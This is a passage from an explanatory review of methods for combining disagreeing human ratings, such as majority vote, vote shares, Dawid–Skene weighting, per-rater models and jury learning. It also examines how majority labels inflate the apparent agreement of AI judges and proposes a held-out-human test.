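Some evidence suggests that how disagreement is handled matters in practice. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares models trained on feedback from different groups and with different ways of combining it. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), that work shows that both whose feedback is used and how it is combined can change how the trained model behaves.

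*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech, suggests that majority labels make a classifier too confident on disputed posts. That reward models may have the same problem is presented only as a hypothesis, because the experiments cover one data set and one type of model. The paper also warns that a 2–1 vote may just mean that one person misread the post.

### What "The Consensus Trap" establishes

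In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make a much broader case against majority voting. They reviewed 346 papers published at seven conferences from 2020 to 2025 and grouped the findings by theme. They took no new measurements, so their evidence comes from the papers they cite. In one of these, changing the composition of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. In another, disagreement about hate speech from conflict zones could reach 71%.

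Munir and colleagues interpret majority voting as "a primary site of demographic discrimination" that typically favours a Western, White and male perspective. The results of the studies above are more mixed. The sentiment data showed no significant gender difference, and the majority agreed with most Black raters on the lynching conversation. In the jury study, 86% of decisions stayed the same.

People can agree on a clear question without any filtering, so the review goes too far in claiming that high agreement requires removing dissenting raters or labels. Filters like those used for HelpSteer2 do raise kappa, though. Calling the loss of minority judgements "epistemic violence" is a moral argument that agreement statistics can't settle.

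The review cannot show how common the problem is either. Its search terms included neutral ones such as "ground truth", but also "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which probably favoured researchers who already shared the concern.

### Keep the votes, or average them

The simplest alternative is to store the number of votes for each label. A model can then learn to predict that 20% of people will object to a joke, instead of learning that the joke is acceptable. Small panels are enough to estimate this rate across many similar jokes, but not for a single joke. If 20% of people object to a joke, a panel of three has about a 50% chance of including no one who objects.

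*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) argues that if the labels are meant to survey people's beliefs, reducing them to a single answer defeats the purpose. Researchers also have to decide whose beliefs to represent, since a precise estimate from the wrong population is of little use. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model's own answers by training the model to match the spread of human answers to each question.

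Vote counts still don't show whether the same people dissent each time. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore recommend releasing each person's labels under an anonymous identifier, with information about their background where researchers can share it responsibly. HelpSteer2 originally provided only average scores, but *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that a later release includes the individual ratings.

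Every rating affects an average, and averaging works well for comparing systems on a numerical scale. But an average can also hide the smaller group's objection. If a fifth of people rate a joke 5 for harm and the rest rate it 1, the average is 1.8, so a researcher who counts only averages above 3 as harmful will label it harmless.

### Weight raters by estimated accuracy

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a procedure that gives more weight to accurate raters without needing an answer key. A common version works as follows:

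1. Take the majority label as a first guess at each item's right label.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each label when the right label is "harmful" and when it is "acceptable".
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

Suppose one rater is 95% accurate, two are 70% accurate, and both labels are equally common. If only the best rater calls an answer harmful, the odds that it is harmful are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70)² = 3.5 to 1. The procedure would label it harmful, with a probability of 78%, although the majority label is "acceptable".

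This procedure works well if each item has one right label and raters make their mistakes independently. When raters have different values, it can make the loss worse. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the smaller group objects to many jokes that the first guess calls acceptable, so the procedure treats its members as prone to false alarms. Their votes then no longer decide the label when two of them outvote someone from the larger group. Only the jokes whose panels come entirely from the smaller group are still labelled harmful, which is about one in 100 instead of ten in 100.

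### Model raters or groups separately

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained one model with a separate output for each rater and tested it on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech. Taking the majority of the predicted labels gave an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels. On six emotions, the model with separate outputs scored higher on only two. It scored higher on four after the researchers excluded people with few ratings, but the ranges still largely overlapped.

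For hate speech and almost all the emotion tests, the spread of the predicted labels matched real disagreement between raters better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. A moderation system could use this spread to send disputed posts to a person.

Modelling every rater is difficult if there are hundreds of them or if some rated only a few items. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group raters instead. They calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters on the items both labelled, then use a clustering algorithm to group raters who agree. Each item gets a majority label from each group that rated it, and a model learns to predict each group's labels separately.

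They tested this on data sets in 18 languages, 15 of which had enough raters for clustering. On 11 of those 15, combining one model per cluster scored higher than combining one model per rater. Across all the data sets, including those where each rater counted as a cluster, a shared model with separate outputs raised the average F1 score from 42.7 to 54.1 for sentiment, from 45.1 to 49.2 for emotion and from 61.2 to 73.9 for hate speech.

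These averages probably overstate the benefit. Several of the majority-label models had apparently learned nothing, because they scored almost exactly what they would have by giving every text the most common label. For Mozambican Portuguese, 66% of the texts are neutral, so labelling every text neutral would score 26.5, which is the published baseline. On Hausa and Igbo sentiment, where the baselines scored above 70, the gains were less than one point.

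Belay and colleagues also take a majority vote across the clusters and test the result against majority labels. Higher scores therefore show that modelling the clusters separately helps predict the majority label, not that it preserves minority judgements. If the people who object to the disability jokes formed one of three clusters, the other two would outvote them. To keep their view, researchers would have to use each cluster's predictions before the vote combines them.

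### Choose a jury

A researcher can also decide in advance whose votes should count. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model predicts how individual raters would judge a new item, and the user chooses the make-up of the jury. A five-person jury would call all the disability jokes harmful if at least three seats went to people who object to them, and none of them harmful otherwise.

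This makes the choice of voters explicit, but someone still has to justify it. One could reasonably argue that disabled people should have most of the seats because the jokes are about them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) adds that people who never rate anything may also have a legitimate interest in how the labels are defined and collected.

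Predicted jurors may be a poor substitute for real ones. According to Belay and colleagues, jury learning needs details such as raters' race, education, politics and religiosity. When Rastogi and colleagues asked a small language model to rate images as a member of a given demographic group, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.23 with that group's real ratings. That was better than the 0.02 without demographic information, but still far too low for the model to replace real raters, though a larger model might do better.

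### What majority voting does well

Majority voting is easy to explain and check, and it needs no information about the raters. It also limits the effect of careless raters. Suppose two careful raters find 800 outputs acceptable and a third clicks at random. Majority voting would label all 800 acceptable, whereas a rule that flags an output when any rater objects would flag about 400.

Some minority judgements should not decide the result. If a fifth of raters could block jokes about disability, a prejudiced fifth could, under the same rule, block every story about a gay couple. The vote counts could be identical in both cases, so researchers need to know the raters' reasons. Rastogi and colleagues let raters explain their scores and collected more than 5,000 comments.

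Many decisions also need a single answer. A developer must either release or block an output, and even the reviewers for *The Consensus Trap* moved a paper to the next stage when two of three agreed. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* draws a comparison with courts, where the majority decides the case but dissenting opinions stay on record.

| Method | Suitable tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
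| Majority label | Questions with a right answer that most raters can find, or decisions that need one answer | Drops the views of a consistent minority |
| Shares of votes | Surveys of opinion and the search for disputed outputs | Needs many raters to describe a single item |
| Average score | Comparisons of systems on a numerical scale | Hides divisions |
| Dawid–Skene | Questions with a right answer and raters of unequal skill | Treats a consistent minority as inaccurate |
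| Separate models | Large data sets in which each person or cluster rated many items | A final vote can remove the minority again |
| Chosen jury | Decisions that mainly affect an identifiable group | Depends on who selects the jury |

Researchers can combine these methods if they keep the individual votes. For the disability jokes, a developer could report that 20% of raters object and ask a jury of disabled people whether the jokes should be blocked. With only the majority labels, the developer might never learn that any raters objected.

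## Using majority labels to grade an AI judge

Before researchers replace human raters with an AI judge, they usually test the judge against people. Several people rate each item, and the researchers combine the ratings into one label and count how often the judge matches it. They then compare this figure with the agreement between two people. If the judge's figure is at least as high, they conclude that it can replace a human rater.

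He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. Zeng and colleagues had six people rate commit messages, the short notes in which programmers explain a change to their code. GPT-4's scores correlated with the six people's average about as well as two people's scores correlated with each other, which Zeng and colleagues took as evidence of comparable performance. But this comparison favours GPT-4, because averaging six ratings partly cancels out individual errors, and each person was compared with only one other person.

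### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

Consider again a panel of three raters with two balanced labels and a kappa of 0.4. Under the error model, each rater is right on 82% of items, two raters agree on 70%, and the majority label is right on 91%. Now add an AI judge that is also right on 82% of items and makes its mistakes independently. It matches the majority label when both are right or both are wrong:

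0.82 × 0.91 + 0.18 × 0.09 = 0.76

The judge's 76% looks better than the humans' 70%, although the judge and the humans are equally accurate. A judge that was right on only 74% of items would match the majority on 70% and appear as accurate as the humans. The advantage grows with larger panels, and the equally accurate judge would match the majority of five raters on 79% of items.

Some researchers make the opposite mistake and score each panel member against a majority that includes that person's own vote. This raises the human score to 85%. The fair comparison is between the AI judge and a fourth person who did not vote.

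| Comparison | All items | Panel unanimous (55%) | Panel split 2 to 1 (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two panel members with each other | 70% | 100% | 33% |
| Panel member with the majority, own vote included | 85% | 100% | 67% |
| Fourth person with the majority | 76% | 81% | 70% |
| Equally accurate AI judge with the majority | 76% | 81% | 70% |

The judge's advantage depends on why people disagree. In the Beta example of the opinion model, a fourth person matches the majority on 73% of items. If people are instead unanimous about 40% of items and evenly divided on the rest, a fourth person matches the majority on 70%, and the usual comparison is fair.

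### How high agreement can go

Comparing the judge with individual people removes the advantage it gets from the vote, but the judge can still score higher than a person. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. One task was to decide which of two explanations of interest rates showed more knowledge. On 140 pairs judged by more than one person, two people agreed 75.2% of the time, while JEV agreed with 80.1% of the individual judgements. They explain that a model that follows the majority will agree with any one rater more often than two raters agree with each other.

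They also calculate that no model could have matched more than 87.1% of these judgements, because any answer to a disputed pair contradicts somebody. That limit is too high for new judgements, because each pair had only two or three judgements on average and a model could reach 87.1% only by knowing how those particular people had voted. The best possible score on new judgements depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. It is about 85.5% if the same share of people choose the more popular answer on every pair, but only 75.2% if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly divided on the others. JEV may therefore have less room to improve than the 87.1% limit suggests.

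For numerical scores, Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a ceiling on the correlation between a model and a panel's average ratings:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the average ratings)

The derivation imagines a perfect predictor that gives each item the average score it would receive from a very large number of such raters. A real panel's averages vary more than these scores, because they also depend on who happened to rate each item. The correlation between the two is:

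√(variance of the perfect scores / variance of the panel's averages)

The ratio under the root is the panel's reliability. To estimate it, a researcher divides the variance of each item's ratings by its number of ratings, then averages the results over the items. This gives the variance due to noise. Subtracting it from the variance of the panel's averages gives the variance of the perfect scores. The method allows some items to have more ratings or more disagreement than others. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

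Cumlin tested the estimate by splitting the raters in each of four data sets into two halves. The square of the ceiling estimated from one half should equal the correlation between the halves. The square was close to the correlation in three data sets (0.798 against 0.801, 0.734 against 0.728, and 0.499 against 0.502) and too low in the fourth (0.258 against 0.297).

The ceiling helps separate a model's faults from noise in the ratings. In Cumlin's example, a model that predicts speech quality had a correlation of 0.873 with human ratings, against a ceiling of 0.954. For recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.392, but the ceiling was also lower, at 0.701. The model reached 92% of the possible correlation overall and 56% on the distorted recordings. Noisier ratings explain part of the drop, but the model was also worse at judging these recordings.

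*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) derives the same ceiling and shows how it rises with the number of votes per item. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, the ceiling is 0.63 with one rating per item, 0.82 with three and 0.88 with five. The paper also shows that a model's expected mean squared error can't be lower than the average variance of the votes divided by the number of votes per item. If the votes have a variance of 1 and four people rate each item, even a perfect model will typically miss the panel's average by half a point.

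These limits apply to how well a judge can predict the labels of a particular kind of rater. Pieper and Voran assume that the average of many votes approaches the true quality. If all the raters favour long answers, a judge with the same bias can come close to the ceiling, and a judge without it will score lower.

An ordinary human rater would also fall well short of the ceiling. By Spearman's formula, the expected correlation between one more person and the panel's average is:

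√(reliability of one rating × reliability of the average)

With three raters and a reliability of 0.40 for each rating, the expected correlation between one individual and the panel's combined label is √(0.40 × 0.67) = 0.52. Two individuals correlate at only 0.40, and a perfect predictor would reach 0.82 against the panel. If a paper reports only the panel size and the agreement between individuals, readers can use this formula to estimate the human score that the judge should match.

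### Disputed items favour any outsider

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, showed that overall agreement can hide large differences between items. In MNLI, one of their data sets, five people judged whether each statement followed from a short text. The researchers grouped the items by how many people had chosen the winning label, and used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

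| Votes for the winning label | Share of items | Between humans | Judge with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5 of 5 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 5 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 3 of 5 or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge appears to match humans overall, but it does better than they do only on disputed items and worse on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that disputed items largely create the impression that AI judges approximate the human majority. They illustrate this with a labeller that answers at random. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any third answer must match one of them, so random answers agree with each person half the time, even though the two people never agree with each other.

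Grouping the items also shows that the judge contradicted the human majority on 11% of the unanimous items. This doesn't prove that the judge is worse than a person. Humans score 1.00 on those items only because the researchers selected items on which all five agreed, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. The three-rater example produces the same pattern with a judge that is exactly as accurate as the humans.

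### Putting a human through the same test

He and colleagues therefore added a matched human baseline. They held out each rater in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the other raters' scores, much as they compared the judge with the median of the whole panel. They did this for three existing sets of ratings:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code, with three ratings each for content, conciseness and fluency
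- 400 commit messages, which six people rated for how well they described a change and explained the reason for it
- 124 pieces of Java code, which nine computer science students rated for readability

For each set, they used the judge that had performed best in the original study: GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. The table again gives Krippendorff's alpha.

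| Ratings | Judge with the panel | Between humans | Held-out human with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages, describing the change | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, explaining the reason | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

On readability, Mistral Large scores 0.28 and a held-out student scores 0.40, although 124 items are too few for that difference to be statistically significant. Mistral Large appears to beat humans when its score is compared with their 0.23 instead. The formula for one more rater also gives 0.40, using a reliability of 0.23 and eight other raters. GPT-4's lead in judging how well messages explain the reason for a change also disappears when it is compared with a held-out human. The original judges scored below the held-out human in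 all nine comparisons, including those for conciseness and fluency.

He and colleagues then grouped the items by how much the raters agreed. On half of the commit messages, the six ratings of how well the reason was explained differed by at least two points. GPT-4 scored 0.63 on these messages, while agreement between humans was 0.40. The held-out human scored 0.57, so GPT-4's lead over that human was 0.06, which was not significant. When one group of three raters decided which messages were disputed and a different group provided the labels, the lead was 0.03.

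The AI judge, GPT-4-turbo, still outscored a held-out human on the disputed code summaries. These were the 23 Java and 68 Python summaries to which all three raters had given different content scores. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.45 on the Java summaries and 0.41 on the Python ones, while the held-out human scored about zero on both, so the judge led by a significant 0.43 in each language. But the researchers had chosen these summaries because the human raters disagreed, without considering GPT-4-turbo's scores.

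To measure the effect of this selection, He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place. They used one of the three ratings as the judge's score and counted a summary as disputed if the other two differed. This human "judge" also appeared to beat the human baseline, by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries and against the same two ratings, GPT-4-turbo beat the baseline by only 0.26 and 0.30. Its lead is therefore no evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than a person does.

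Selecting items by agreement also inflates the human score when the held-out rater's own label counts toward that agreement. In the main analysis, the held-out human scored 1.00 on commit messages with unanimous labels. When only the other five raters' labels determined unanimity, this fell to 0.93 for describing the change and 0.76 for explaining the reason. GPT-4 was still significantly worse, so selection does not fully explain its weakness on clear cases. On readability, the same correction reduced Mistral Large's deficit on high-agreement items from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

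### Newer judges and a single score

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. All three scored significantly below the held-out human in every overall comparison, and none consistently improved on the original judges. The researchers reused the original studies' prompts, so prompts written for the newer models might have produced better results.

A low alpha may also matter less if the judge will only be used to compare systems, because a difference in strictness alone can cause it.

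AI judges sometimes scored higher than human raters. On readability, CodeVisionary, a system in which several AI agents discuss a score, reached 0.52, against 0.40 for the held-out human. Its lead was statistically significant in a stricter check that scored both against the same eight raters.

For studies that need one number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. A score of 0 means the judge does no better than random scoring, and 1 means its ratings are as close to the human ratings as the human ratings are to each other. Items on which people agree count more, and heavily disputed items don't count at all.

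This weighting brings back the selection problem. In the example with three raters who are each 82% accurate, only unanimous items would count. Random scoring would be wrong on 50% of these, and an equally accurate fourth person would disagree with the panel on 19%. That person's score would be (0.50 − 0.19) / 0.50 = 0.62, so a judge with a score well below 1 may still be as good as a human. The measure also ignores the items on which tastes differ most, so it poorly summarizes how well a judge handles questions of opinion.

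### When more than one label is defensible

A held-out human makes the comparison fairer, but the test still assumes that each rater has one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens under forced choice, when a rater considers several answers reasonable but has to choose one. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

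Suppose raters consider 40 of 100 comments clearly acceptable, 20 clearly toxic and 40 borderline, meaning that either label is defensible. When they must choose one label, they call the borderline comments acceptable. Judge A labels every clear case correctly but calls the borderline comments toxic. Judge B calls the borderline comments acceptable but gets ten clear cases wrong. Judge A matches the raters' forced choices on 60% of the comments and judge B on 90%. If raters can instead give a response set, which includes every label they find defensible, judge A gives a defensible label for all 100 comments and judge B for only 90, so judge A scores higher.

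Researchers can't recover response sets, meaning all the labels each person would accept, from forced choices. Suppose 30% of people choose "toxic" for a comment. If the other 70% would all reject that label, only 30% of people consider it reasonable. But if three in ten of the others would also accept it, the share is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 51%. A platform that removes comments when at least half of people would accept "toxic" should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

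Guerdan and colleagues tested five AI judges on Civil Comments, a set of online comments with human toxicity ratings. The answers "not toxic" and "hard to say" were combined in the data. Raters had to pick one answer, so the researchers tried several assumptions about how many people who gave either of these answers would also have accepted "toxic". They measured how often each judge would agree with the human raters on whether to remove a comment.

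| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Best judge | Judge chosen by agreement with the majority | Judge chosen by similarity of response sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.96 |

Choosing the judge that agreed most with the majority always led to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At an assumed share of 30%, that judge made the right decision on 55% of comments, while the best judge did so on 84%. The paper's headline claim that the usual method can select a judge that performs 34% worse is based on this gap. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the tests to 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a largest loss of 31%.

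The Civil Comments results also show that using response sets doesn't guarantee a better choice of judge. At assumed shares of 0% to 20%, the response-set measure in the table picked Mistral Small, which did far worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mistral Small's scores rose from 0.06 to 1.00 as the assumed share increased, which would fit a judge that calls almost every comment toxic. Another measure, which checks whether the judge's single label is among those that people accept, never picked a judge that scored more than 0.20 below the best. The case study shows that the choice of measure matters, but it doesn't establish which judge is best because nobody knows the true share.

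A simple remedy is to let raters say that both answers are reasonable. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with this option was as good for selecting judges as three ratings per item without it.

### A fairer test for an AI judge

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Collect at least four independent ratings per item, preferably six. Hold out one rater and score both that person and the judge against the majority of the others. Repeat this for every rater and average the results. An even number of raters avoids ties on yes-or-no questions.
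2. Use the same coefficient and the same items for the judge and the human, and treat ties the same way.
3. Use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores.
4. Report both scores for items with high, partial and low consensus, with the number of items in each group. Let some raters decide which group an item belongs to and use others to score it. With six raters, three can do each job.
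5. If more than one answer may be defensible, let raters say so, and report how often the judge gives an answer that they accept.
6. Name the panel, including who the raters were, how many rated each item, what instructions they received and how the researchers combined their ratings.

In the step 4 scoring, holding out one rater leaves only two others, who may disagree on a yes-or-no question. Researchers can avoid the tie by comparing the judge and the held-out rater with each remaining rater separately.

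If the judge scores higher than the held-out human, it is more accurate than a typical rater, provided each item has a right label and errors are independent. When the ratings are a matter of taste, a higher score means the judge is better at predicting what most of the panel will say, which doesn't make its opinion more correct than a dissenter's.

Naming the panel is essential because a judge can agree with one group and not with another. The AI judge tested on SummEval agreed with the experts but not with the crowdworkers.
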